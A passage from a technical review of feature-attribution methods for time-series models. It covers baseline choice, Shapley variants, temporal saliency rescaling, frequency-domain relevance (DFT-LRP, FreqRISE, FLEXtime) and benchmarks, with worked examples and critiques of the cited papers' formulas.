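Suppose a model predicts a building's need for heating as 20 minus the outdoor temperature in degrees Celsius. On a day at 0 °C it predicts 20. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline both give the temperature a score of 0, so the entire output comes from the bias. If the model is rewritten to take the temperature in Fahrenheit, the input becomes 32 and its score becomes −17.8, even though the weather and the prediction are the same.

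An average reading makes a better baseline here. With an average of 10 °C, or 50 °F, the score is 10 in both units. But in *XTSC-Bench*, Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023) warn that class means, another standard replacement, can carry information just as zeros can. A zero might be the anomaly a model is meant to detect. Replacing a whole heart trace with its average produces a flat line, which a doctor would treat as an emergency.

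Integrated Gradients also evaluates the model on scaled-down copies of the series. A heartbeat at a tenth of its normal height may be unlike anything in the training data, so the gradients there may be poor evidence of how the model responds to real recordings.

Replacing a single step can also make a series implausible, because a value that is common across the series may be unlikely at that point. Suppose each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise with a variance of 1. The series has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.3. If the values on either side of a step are both 2.3, the value between them has an expected value of about 2.3 and a standard deviation of 0.74. Setting that step to the average of 0 puts it about three standard deviations from its expected value.

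Even when the model is retrained on altered series, the results still depend on the values used as replacements. *TimeSliver* (2026) retrains classifiers using only the highest-ranked time steps, and notes that the results vary with whether zeros or estimated values fill the gaps. It averages the accuracy over four architectures to make the comparison fairer. Höllig and colleagues draw replacements from the process that generated the data, which is possible only when the data are synthetic.

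### Two models that agree on all real data

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a preprint from July 2026, isolates the effect of dependence with just two time steps. In one of its examples, the second value is always a fixed multiple of the first. If that multiple is 0.5, consider two forecasting models:

$$f_A = x_2, \qquad f_B = x_2 + 0.5\,(x_2 - 0.5\,x_1).$$

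(The preprint doesn't give specific values for the constants, but its reported scores match 0.5.) The term that $f_B$ adds is zero for every series that can occur, so the two models always make the same forecast. But the derivative of $f_B$ with respect to the first value is −0.25.

For the values 4 and 2, both models forecast 2. Gradient × Input gives scores of 0 and 2 for $f_A$, but −1 and 3 for $f_B$. Both pairs sum to 2, so checking conservation would not reveal the difference. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores, even though the second value is half the first at every point on its path. The problem is that the derivative with respect to the first value describes a change in that value while the second stays fixed, which never happens in the data.

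The preprint judges explanations by a graph of dependencies. An arrow runs from an input to the forecast only if the forecast still depends on that input once all the other inputs are known, considering only values that can occur. An explanation is "DAG-faithful" (a DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of arrows without loops) if its scores imply the same dependencies. Two requirements follow:

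- Models that agree on all possible data must receive the same scores.
- An input that adds nothing once the others are known must have a score of zero.

The table shows the average size of the score each method gave to the first value. In the middle column, the second value also contains random noise, so the first value carries information of its own.

| Method | Model uses only the second value | Model really uses both values | Model adds a term that is always zero |
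|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, Temporal Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT, WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

All the gradient and Shapley-type methods give the first value a score in the last column. This includes TimeSHAP and ShapTime, which were made for sequences, so adapting a method to time series does not guarantee that it avoids this error. FIT and WinIT replace removed values with realistic ones from a trained generator, and Dynamask learns which values to blur. All three avoid the error, but FIT and WinIT also miss the real influence in the middle column, and Dynamask barely detects it. In the preprint, a score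 of 0.01 counts as a success for Dynamask and a failure for TS-MULE, which is a very fine distinction for estimated scores.

The preprint's theory also has weaknesses. It sketches a proof that SHAP (a family of methods that estimate Shapley values) gives the first value a nonzero score even when the model uses only the second, but its own table shows 0.00 for KernelSHAP. The proof works when Shapley values are computed by filling in missing inputs according to their correlations, but fails when those correlations are ignored, because the Shapley values then contain no indirect effects, as *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows for linear models.

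The graph criterion also fails in the example meant to illustrate it. If the second value is always half the first, each value determines the other, so neither adds information once the other is known. Under the preprint's definition, neither value has an arrow to the forecast, so both should score zero even though the forecast is 2. The criterion makes more sense when dependence is strong but imperfect, as in most real data. The preprint proposes recording influence separately for each source channel, target channel and time lag, but leaves open the problem of finding a method that meets its requirements.

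### True to the model or true to the data

Whether −0.25 is a mistake depends on the question being asked. If the first sensor fails and reports 0 while the second still reads 2, $f_A$ forecasts 2 and $f_B$ forecasts 3. An engineer checking for such faults would want to know that the models differ in this case.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, make this argument for Shapley values, which require a way to leave inputs out. The interventional version fills in the missing inputs without regard to the known ones. For a linear model, an input with weight $\beta_i$ and average $\mu_i$ then gets $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. The observational version fills in values that are likely given the known inputs. If both time steps average zero, the scores for the values 4 and 2 are:

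| Shapley values | $f_A$: first, second | $f_B$: first, second |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Observational | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the observational version, either value alone determines the forecast. Whichever is added first gets all the credit, so on average they share it equally. This treats the two models alike, as the preprint requires, but gives half the credit to a value that $f_A$ never uses.

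Chen and colleagues illustrate the choice with two experiments on data other than time series. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. The researchers ranked each borrower's features by their Shapley values and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. This is expected because the test, like the interventional version, changes features one at a time regardless of how they are correlated.

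In the second, they used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to correlated genes that the model didn't use. Chen and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is better for most explanations of a model, and the observational version is better for learning about the world.

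Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, whereas Aas and colleagues argue that it can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores. In the two-step example, if the factor in front of the added term is 100 instead of 0.5, the scores for $f_B$ are −200 and 202, although the forecast is still 2. These scores correctly describe a model that would react very strongly to a faulty sensor, but they are useless for explaining what supported this forecast. Neighbouring time steps are nearly equal in many series, so large scores that cancel each other are a real risk.

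### Right time steps, wrong channels

A series with several channels adds a difficulty, which Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) measured directly in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They built 70 synthetic datasets from ten designs and seven random processes, such as pure noise and noisy waves. Each series had 50 time steps and 50 channels. In most designs, they made a known block of cells informative by raising its values by 1 in one class and lowering them by 1 in the other. The block could be in the middle, move from series to series, or cover only a few channels or a few time steps.

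They tested ten attribution methods on four kinds of network: two recurrent networks, a temporal convolutional network (which slides its filters along the time axis) and a transformer. They reported results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy. They tested each ranking by replacing its top cells with new draws from the original random process, because zeros would create off-distribution inputs. They also measured precision, roughly the share of the relevance that fell on informative cells, and recall, which reflects how much of the informative block the method found.

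The methods were generally good at finding the informative time steps but poor at finding the informative channels within them. If one channel in a time step had a high score, almost all the others did too. Precision and recall depended more on the network than on the attribution method, and for one recurrent network the rankings were no better than random in the removal test. A steep drop in accuracy was also a poor sign of correct scores, since the methods with the steepest drops often had the lowest precision and recall.

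When an image network treated the whole series from the same data as a picture, the scores separated informative cells from the rest. Ismail and colleagues also fed 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits to the temporal network as 28 channels, two channels, or one channel of 784 steps. The maps were clear with one channel and harder to read with two or 28. They concluded that the methods fail when time and channels are both present, but could not explain why. They also advised against simply treating time series as images, because this can make the model less accurate.

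A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of the benchmark objected that most of its datasets were really images with one axis labelled as time. The published version uses processes in which each value depends on earlier ones, but the objection still partly holds because the channels are independent of one another and the class usually depends on a raised or lowered block, not on a rhythm or a delayed effect.

### The two-step rescaling

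Since the methods found the right time steps, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring time and channels separately. Their temporal saliency rescaling works on top of any attribution method:

1. Set all channels to zero at one time step, recompute the whole map of scores, and add up the absolute changes. The total is the relevance of that time step.
2. For each time step above a chosen threshold, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way. The total is the relevance of that channel.
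3. Multiply the two numbers to get the score of the cell.

The table shows results for the temporal convolutional network. The first two columns give the combined area for precision and recall, where higher is better. The last two summarize accuracy as the top cells are removed, where lower is better.

| Method | Precision and recall, middle block | Precision and recall, moving block | Accuracy area, middle block | Accuracy area, moving block |
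|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 | 64.90 | 95.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.241 | 64.00 | 92.90 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 | 68.30 | 94.05 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 0.335 | 62.20 | 84.00 |

The rescaling improves every measure, but the results are still modest. In these two designs, more than 35% of the data is informative, so even random scores should have a precision of around 0.35. The rescaling didn't help SmoothGrad, possibly because the added noise changes the maps anyway.

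The method requires a lot of computation. Without a threshold, a series with 50 time steps and 50 channels needs 50 maps for the first stage and 2,500 for the second. The ten-second electrocardiogram with 12 leads would need 65,000 in total. A faster variant masks each time step once and each channel once, which reduces the electrocardiogram's total to 5,012, but it gives each channel the same relative importance at every time step.

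The method also brings back the zero baseline. Zero is harmless in most of the synthetic datasets, where it lies halfway between the two classes, but it may not be harmless in real data. Multiplying absolute changes also discards the sign of each score and its relation to the output.

Rescaling has another weakness with linear models. A linear model's gradient is the same for every input, so masking never changes the map, and the rescaled gradient scores are all zero. With Gradient × Input, the rescaled scores are not all zero, but they are distorted. Suppose two channels have scores of 3 and 1 at one time step, and 2 and 0 at another. The time steps then have relevance 4 and 2, and multiplying each score by its time step's relevance gives 12 and 4 for the first and 4 and 0 for the second. A cell that contributed 1 now ties with one that contributed 2, although the original scores were exactly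 right.

### Later tests of the rescaling

Höllig and colleagues generated new datasets in the same way and tested four methods with and without rescaling. They trained a convolutional and a recurrent network on each dataset and kept those with more than 90% accuracy. Without rescaling, the methods placed slightly more of their highest-ranked cells in the informative region. Rescaling had mixed effects on the share of total relevance inside that region. On single-channel data, it helped the plain gradient and hurt Gradient SHAP. Two of the four methods were SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP, for which Ismail and colleagues had already found little benefit, so the test was less favourable to rescaling than it looks. Still, the original advantage of rescaling evidently depends on the network and the base method.

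In *WinTSR*, Islam and Fox (2024) compared 11 methods on three real datasets, covering electricity use, road traffic and the survival of hospital patients. The correct scores weren't known, so they masked either the highest-scoring 5% to 15% of cells or all the other cells, and measured how much the output changed. The original rescaling, combined with Integrated Gradients, ranked fourth, third and fifth on the three datasets. A much simpler method, which replaces one cell at a time and records the change in the output, ranked second on all three.

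The simple method took about 2 to 6 minutes on four of the networks, while the rescaling took 176 to 1,002 minutes. Islam and Fox did not run the rescaling on the fifth, a large pretrained model, because it would have taken too long. Their own method, WinTSR, ranked first each time. It also multiplies a score for the time step by a score for the cell, but it measures changes in the output rather than in the map, which makes it almost as fast as the simple method.

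The test probably favours methods that compute their scores by masking cells, since it judges scores the same way. The replacements were random numbers from a normal distribution. Each is plausible on its own in normalized data, but together they turn a smooth curve into a jagged one.

The benchmark and the rescaling remain in use. *An Explainable Neural Radiomic Sequence Model with Spatiotemporal Continuity* (2025), a study of lung scans, describes the rescaling as a way to adapt Integrated Gradients to time series. According to *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026), current tools include synthetic datasets designed by Ismail and colleagues. In the frameworks that review analysed, 44 of the 52 metrics for evaluating explanations can handle time series, but only two were developed specifically for them.

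## Moving relevance from time steps to frequencies

A score for a single time step cannot express a rhythm, so Vielhaben and colleagues (*Pattern Recognition*, 2024) transfer the scores from time steps to frequencies. The model still takes the original series as input and needs no retraining. Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues had already defined frequency features for SHAP in *timeXplain* (2020), but SHAP has to run the model many times. The newer method needs only the time-step scores and one further calculation.

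### A transform and its inverse

The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites a series of $N$ readings as a sum of waves. Wave $k$ completes $k$ cycles over the series. The transform gives each wave's amplitude, or strength, and its phase, the point in the cycle where it starts. The inverse transform adds the waves to recover the original readings.

A virtual inspection layer places a transform $T$ and its inverse in front of a trained model:

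$$f(x) = f\bigl(T^{-1}(T(x))\bigr).$$

The DFT and its inverse cancel, so inserting both before the model leaves its output unchanged. The inverse and the original model together form a model that takes frequency components as input, and any attribution method can score those components. The DFT and its inverse can also go between two hidden layers, and other invertible linear transforms can replace the DFT.

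Once LRP has scored the time steps, scoring the frequencies only requires propagating those scores back through one more linear layer, the inverse transform. Vielhaben and colleagues call this combination DFT-LRP.

### The rule for frequencies

The transform and its inverse are

$$y_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i kn/N}, \qquad x_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} y_k\, e^{2\pi i kn/N}.$$

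Each $y_k$ is a complex number with amplitude $r_k$ and phase $\varphi_k$. The readings are real numbers, so the imaginary parts in the second sum cancel, which leaves

$$x_n = \sum_k z_{kn}, \qquad z_{kn} = \frac{r_k}{\sqrt N}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi kn}{N} + \varphi_k\right).$$

Every reading is therefore a plain sum without a bias, and $z_{kn}$ is the part of it that comes from frequency $k$. The LRP rule for linear layers divides the relevance $R_n$ of each reading in proportion to these parts:

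$$R_k = \sum_n \frac{z_{kn}}{x_n}\,R_n = \frac{r_k}{\sqrt N}\sum_n \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi kn}{N} + \varphi_k\right)\frac{R_n}{x_n}.$$

(The preprint treats the real and imaginary parts of $y_k$ as separate inputs and adds their scores, which gives the same result. Its final formula leaves out the factor $1/\sqrt N$ and has a minus sign before the phase, which does not fit its own definition of the transform.)

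Conservation follows from swapping the order of the sums. The parts $z_{kn}$ of a reading add up to $x_n$, so

$$\sum_k R_k = \sum_n \frac{R_n}{x_n}\sum_k z_{kn} = \sum_n R_n.$$

For a real-valued series, the frequencies $k$ and $N-k$ together describe one wave and receive equal scores, so a plot needs to show only half of the frequencies. The frequency $k = 0$ represents the mean of the series.

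### One cosine cycle in eight samples

Let the input be one cycle of a cosine in eight samples, and let a linear model use the same eight numbers as its weights:

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and weight | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Relevance | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The output is 4. The transform has an amplitude of $\sqrt 2$ at $k = 1$ and $k = 7$, and zero everywhere else. Dividing the relevance by the reading gives back the weight, so

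$$R_1 = \frac{\sqrt 2}{\sqrt 8}\sum_n \cos^2\!\left(\frac{2\pi n}{8}\right) = \tfrac12 \times 4 = 2,$$

and $R_7$ is also 2. Six nonzero scores in time become a single wave with a relevance of 4. The example also works as a test of the phase sign. If a sine replaces the cosine in both the input and the weights, the scores should stay at 2, but the formula with the minus sign gives −2.

DFT-LRP uses only the readings and their relevance, so two models with the same time scores for an input also get the same frequency scores. The frequency detector and the loudness meter from the previous section therefore still get identical scores when the input is a pure wave. Their scores differ when the input contains a second wave, which gets zero relevance for the detector but a share of the relevance for the loudness meter.

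### Readings of exactly zero

The formula divides by each reading, which is impossible when the reading is zero. Vielhaben and colleagues treat 0/0 as zero. This keeps the total relevance correct, because a zero reading gets no relevance under the usual LRP rules. However, it can change how much relevance each frequency gets.

Suppose the series is $1 + \cos(2\pi n/8)$ and the model computes $x_0 + x_4$. The values at these two steps are 2 and 0, so the output is 2. The mean contributes 1 at each step, for a total of 2. The cosine contributes 1 at step 0 and −1 at step 4, for a total of 0. But DFT-LRP ignores step 4, where the mean and the cosine cancel, and divides the relevance of step 0 equally between them. Each gets 1, and the scores still sum to 2.

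Gradient × Input on the model with the inverse transform attached gives the correct 2 and 0, since it never divides by a reading. The difference could matter in practice because researchers often pad short recordings with zeros to a fixed length, and every wave in the transform also extends across the padding.

### Short windows

A frequency score covers the whole series and doesn't show when the frequency mattered. The short-time DFT cuts the series into windows, which may overlap, and transforms each one separately. If $w_m(n)$ is the weight of reading $n$ in window $m$, and $W_n$ is the sum of its weights over all windows, the relevance of frequency $k$ in window $m$ is

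$$R_{m,k} = \frac{r_{m,k}}{\sqrt N}\sum_n \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi kn}{N} + \varphi_{m,k}\right)\frac{R_n}{W_n\,x_n}.$$

The total relevance is again the same as the total over the time steps. When windows overlap, each reading's relevance is spread over several of them. The scores in each window sum to the relevance of that window's time steps only if the windows are rectangular and do not overlap.

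Shorter windows locate an event more precisely in time but show its frequency less precisely. In a recording with 8,000 samples per second, a window of 800 samples lasts a tenth of a second and can separate frequencies only if they are at least about 10 hertz apart. A window five times as long can separate frequencies 2 hertz apart, but the event could have occurred anywhere within half a second.

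Cutting a wave at the edges of a window also creates frequencies that the signal does not contain, an effect called spectral leakage. Rectangular windows separate close frequencies of similar strength well, but they can let a strong wave hide a weak one at a distant frequency. Windows with smooth edges make such weak waves easier to detect but are worse at separating close frequencies. *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification* (2023) uses the short-time version to examine audio classifiers that read raw waveforms.

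### A test with known frequencies

Vielhaben and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic series of 2,560 steps. Each series was a sum of waves with fewer than 60 cycles, and its class depended on which of the waves with 5, 16, 32 and 53 cycles it contained. A small network with two hidden layers learned to distinguish the 16 possible combinations almost perfectly. The table shows how much of the positive relevance fell on the waves that defined the class.

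| Transform | Little noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|
| Whole series | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Windows of half the series | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Windows of a quarter | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Windows of a tenth | 0.36 | 0.29 |

With strong noise, the missing relevance lay on frequencies above those of the waves. When the researchers counted only frequencies up to 60 cycles, the gap between the strong-noise and low-noise results disappeared. Short windows scored low because a wave with 16 cycles over the full series completes only 1.6 in a tenth of it, and so looks much like a wave with 15 or 17. The waves never changed over time, so short windows had no advantage to make up for this.

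LRP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input scored the same because the network was close to linear. The test therefore supports the inspection layer but gives no reason to prefer LRP. The gradient alone scored 0.51 with little noise and 0.46 with strong noise, regardless of the window.

The test also did not penalize the method for missing absent waves, because its definition of a correct answer left them out. The absence of the 5-cycle wave is evidence for some classes, but an absent wave has an amplitude of zero, so this formula can never give it relevance.

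### Spoken digits

AudioMNIST contains 30,000 recordings of 60 people saying the digits 0 to 9. Vielhaben and colleagues trained a convolutional network to recognize the digit from the raw waveform. They then added or deleted time steps, frequencies or time-frequency cells in order of relevance and measured the probability of the correct digit. The area under the probability curve should be high for insertion and low for deletion. The areas use a square-root scale, which gives more weight to the first changes.

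| Method | Insertion: time | Insertion: frequency | Insertion: time-frequency | Deletion: time | Deletion: frequency | Deletion: time-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Gradient alone | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

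LRP is best or tied for best in every column. Its highest insertion score is in the time domain, even though the method is meant to improve on time scores, but scores from different domains are not comparable. Inserting 1% of the time steps produces isolated spikes in a silent recording, while inserting 1% of the frequencies produces a smooth hum. Both inputs are off-distribution, and the network may react to them quite differently. Vielhaben and colleagues make the same point and rely more on the start of the curves, where the input is least damaged. There the probability changed steeply in the frequency and time-frequency domains.

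They also compared how concentrated the maps were, using Shannon entropy, which is low when a few elements hold most of the relevance. LRP's entropy was 6.00 for frequencies, 6.69 for time steps and 7.26 for time-frequency cells, so frequencies appeared to be the simplest description. However, the maximum possible entropy grows with the number of elements, from about 8.3 for 4,000 frequencies to 9.0 for 8,000 time steps and 10.6 for 40,000 time-frequency cells. Dividing each score by its maximum gives 0.72, 0.74 and 0.69, which makes the time-frequency map the simplest.

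Comparing two models in the same domain is safer. One network classified speakers as male or female from the waveform, and another of the same design used the amplitudes of its frequencies. Their relevance over frequencies had an average correlation of only 0.43. For male voices, the waveform model relied on the fundamental frequency, at 99 to 156 hertz, and its next two multiples, while the frequency model relied mostly on the fundamental. For female voices, the frequency model also used frequencies of 18 to 20 hertz, far below any human voice, which suggests that it had learned something from background noise.

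### Planted noise and a suspicious heartbeat model

Vielhaben and colleagues tested whether DFT-LRP can expose a shortcut by adding pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to the spoken zeros in the training data. A model trained on this data classified 98% of recordings with added noise as "zero", whatever the digit. In the frequency domain, its relevance was concentrated below 50 hertz, while a normal model relied on the pitch of the voice and its multiples.

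They write that this behaviour is detectable only after moving to frequencies, which is a slight overstatement. The time map also gave relevance to the silence before and after the spoken digit, which would have made a careful reader suspicious, but it could not have shown that low-frequency noise was the cause.

Vielhaben and colleagues also study a real model that sorts single heartbeats into five types with 95.3% accuracy. For one normal beat, the time map highlighted the sharp central spike, which a cardiologist would also examine, while the frequency map assigned much of the relevance to the signal's mean. The mean was the most relevant component in 44.3% of beats across the test set, and they conclude that the model relies on a shortcut.

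This evidence is weaker than that from the noise experiment. A component's score is proportional to its amplitude, so a trace that lies mostly above zero will tend to have a large score for its mean. The dataset also pads each beat to a fixed length, so the mean depends on the beat's duration, which may be medically informative. Shifting the traces up or down and checking whether the predictions change would test the conclusion directly.

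The method transforms each channel separately, so it cannot show that a model compares two leads of an electrocardiogram. The experiments used only plain multilayer or convolutional networks, so they don't show how well the method works for transformers.

### Masking frequencies

Another way to score frequencies is to remove them and measure the model's output. *FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) deletes a random half of the frequencies, transforms the rest back into a time series and runs the model on it. It repeats this thousands of times and scores each frequency by the average output over the runs that kept it, so it doesn't need the model's gradients.

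On the same kind of synthetic task, when the training data had little noise, 99.1% of the top-ranked frequencies were correct for both LRP and Integrated Gradients, and 100% for FreqRISE. With strong noise, LRP fell to 63.8% and Integrated Gradients to 52.4%, while FreqRISE stayed at 100%. The test signals contained no noise, so the errors must come from what the network learned, such as small irregular weights for frequencies that don't matter. FreqRISE seems to smooth these out by averaging over thousands of masks.

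Results on AudioMNIST were more mixed. For digits, FreqRISE had a deletion area of 0.076 in the time-frequency domain, well below LRP's 0.134, but its lead in the frequency domain was small (0.119 against 0.128). For the speaker's sex, FreqRISE was slightly better than LRP in the frequency domain and slightly worse in the time-frequency domain.

FreqRISE needed 10,000 runs of the model for each of these explanations. It also never gives a score of exactly zero, so its maps look cluttered. On the synthetic task, Brüsch and colleagues removed the clutter by keeping only the top 0.3% of scores, or about four of 1,281 frequencies, which is also the number of waves the model had to detect. A user who didn't know the answer in advance would have trouble choosing such a good threshold.

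Deleting single frequencies can also leave artifacts in the signal, and natural signals usually spread over a range of neighbouring frequencies. *FLEXtime* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a set of filters to split the signal into bands. It learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each band by gradient descent, keeping the prediction the same while letting through as little of the signal as possible. The table shows the probability of the correct class when only the top 10% of frequencies remain. The gradient methods in this comparison used virtual inspection layers, and Integrated Gradients was the best of them.

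| Task | Random | Integrated Gradients | FreqRISE | FLEXtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's sex | 0.606 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.968 |
| Spoken digit | 0.207 | 0.604 | 0.858 | 0.907 |
| Physical activity | 0.245 | 0.814 | 0.836 | 0.854 |
| Epileptic seizure | 0.819 | 0.937 | 0.933 | 0.928 |
| Heartbeat type | 0.811 | 0.715 | 0.862 | 0.868 |
| Sleep stage | 0.289 | 0.714 | 0.638 | 0.746 |

FLEXtime has the best average rank, but the test favors it. FLEXtime is trained to find a small set of frequencies that preserves the prediction, and the test measures almost the same thing. Brüsch and colleagues also used this score on validation data to choose its settings. They did not include LRP in the comparison, so we can't tell from the table whether FLEXtime improves on DFT-LRP. On the heartbeat data, Integrated Gradients did worse than a random choice, and even the best methods did only slightly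 better than random.

The sleep results are easier to check against outside knowledge. For sleep stage N2, the average FLEXtime map had a clear peak near 13 hertz. Sleep researchers recognize this stage partly by short bursts of brain activity at 12 to 14 hertz.

In *Time is Not Enough*, Chung, Jo and colleagues (2024) applied several masking methods to both time steps and time-frequency cells on nine datasets. The average faithfulness of LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered inputs, rose from 0.139 with time steps to 0.146 with time-frequency cells, while that of KernelSHAP fell from 0.131 to 0.128. These differences are far smaller than the variation between classifiers, so masking in the time-frequency domain made little measurable difference to faithfulness in this study.

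### Other transforms

Frequencies are one of several ways to describe a series. In *Explanation Space*, Rezaei and Liu (2024) attach the inverse of any one-to-one transform to a model and then apply standard attribution methods. They object that DFT-LRP works only with LRP, which is true of the closed formula, but Vielhaben and colleagues had already combined the inspection layer with other methods.

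Their more original contribution is a set of transforms that give zero a clearer meaning. One replaces each reading with its change from the previous reading, so zero means nothing changed. Another subtracts the lowest reading from the whole series and stores it as an extra element, so zero can again mean an appliance is off. Changing this element shifts the entire series, and the element tends to get a very large score. Rezaei and Liu leave it out of their results, so the remaining scores no longer add up to the output.

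They tested the maps by setting high-scoring elements to zero and counting how often the predicted class changed. For a convolutional network that classifies heartbeats, zeroing the elements that Integrated Gradients scored highest changed 5% of predictions when the elements were readings, 54% when they were frequencies and 100% when they were changes between readings. The last figure overstates the advantage of scoring changes, because setting one change to zero shifts every later reading, so the same number of deletions alters the input far more.

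Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend Integrated Gradients to complex-valued transforms. Let $g$ be the model with the inverse transform attached, and let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the real and imaginary parts of component $i$, with baseline values $\hat p_i$ and $\hat q_i$. The score adds the contributions of both parts along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

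$$R_i = \int_0^1 \left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial p_i}\,(p_i - \hat p_i) + \frac{\partial g}{\partial q_i}\,(q_i - \hat q_i)\right) d\alpha.$$

Completeness still holds, even for nonlinear transforms, as long as they are invertible and differentiable. For the DFT, a straight line between two series is also a straight line between their frequency representations, so the method is the same as Integrated Gradients with a virtual inspection layer. Kechris and colleagues show this in an appendix. Their final formula has an extra factor of 2, which would change the total in the cosine example from 4 to 8.

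The new method and Integrated Gradients with an inspection layer are equivalent, so they should score the same on digits. However, the new method has a deletion area of 0.19 for frequencies, while the quoted figure for Integrated Gradients with an inspection layer is 0.252. The gap probably comes from details such as the trained network or the number of integration steps. Differences of this size between other methods may have similar causes.

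The clearest application is a model that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. In one recording with an error of less than one beat per minute, the scores were high at the true heart rate and at twice that frequency. In another, with an error of 27 beats per minute, they were high at frequencies unrelated to the heart, such as those produced by arm movements. Over 15 people, removing the top 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 8.5 for random frequencies and 10 for the top 3% of time steps. Much of the difference between frequencies and time steps is expected, because deleting one frequency removes the pulse from the whole recording, while deleting a few time steps leaves most beats in place.

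Kechris and colleagues also explained models, including transformers, in terms of separate sources of brain activity and in terms of trend and season. They warn that a badly chosen transform can produce a neat but misleading map. In *MIX*, Tran, Doan and colleagues (2025) combine several wavelet transforms, which divide a series into short patterns at different time scales, to avoid relying on a single description. They use the scores from one transform to refine those from another, and report better faithfulness and robustness than earlier methods.

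Cross-domain Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness for any model that outputs a number, so at least one axiom for frequency scores in forecasting was already available. *FreqLens* (2026), which presents a method for forecasting models, nevertheless claims that no earlier work provides such axioms.

### When the time map and the frequency map disagree

Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025), in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, argue that choosing the clearer of the time map and the frequency map can hide part of what the model does. If a model uses both a short spike and a steady wave, the time map will show mainly the spike, and the frequency map mainly the wave.

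They detect such cases with the uncertainty principle, a theorem about signals and their Fourier transforms. If a series of $N$ readings has $N_t$ nonzero values and its transform has $N_f$, then

$$N_t\,N_f \ge N.$$

A signal therefore cannot be concentrated in both time and frequency. Rezaei and colleagues test the two attribution maps against a version of the inequality that tolerates small nonzero values. If both maps are too concentrated to satisfy it, the researchers conclude that the maps show different features and that a user needs both.

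With Integrated Gradients, forecasts of Australian electricity demand violated the bound in 39% to 95% of cases, depending on the network, while classifications of heart and breathing signals violated it in at most 3%. The bound was less reliable on synthetic data with known features. The researchers used DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value for a baseline, to explain InceptionTime, a convolutional network. Series with an informative short shape but no informative wave still violated the bound in 42% to 44% of cases. In some of these cases, the frequency map highlighted a wave that had been added at random to both classes.

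The reasoning also has a gap. The theorem applies to a signal and its own transform, but two attribution maps need not be such a pair, even when they explain the same calculation. Suppose a model forecasts the next value by copying the latest one, and the last eight readings are all 1. The time map gives all the relevance to the latest reading. The frequency map gives it all to the mean, the only wave present. Each map has one relevant entry, so the product is $1 \times 1$, far below 8. The time map correctly shows which reading the model used, but a user who saw only the frequency map might think the model averages all eight.

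## Masks and integration paths built for time series, and how they are tested

Several methods score each channel at each time step, so they can show the hour at which a patient's blood pressure began to affect the prediction, which a frequency map can't. These methods replace readings with values more realistic than zero. Researchers often test them on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records for about 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital. The model in these tests uses 48 hours of measurements to predict whether a patient will die.

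### Filling gaps with generated readings

When new measurements arrive, a model's prediction changes. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, score each new reading by how much of that change it accounts for on its own. Their method, FIT (Feature Importance in Time), keeps the reading it is scoring and uses a trained generator to fill in the current readings of all the other channels with plausible values. The score is

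$$I = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{all}} \,\|\, p_{\text{before}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{all}} \,\|\, p_{\text{one}}).$$

Here $p_{\text{before}}$ is the prediction before the new readings, $p_{\text{all}}$ is the prediction with all of them, and $p_{\text{one}}$ is the average prediction when only the scored reading is real. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are equal.

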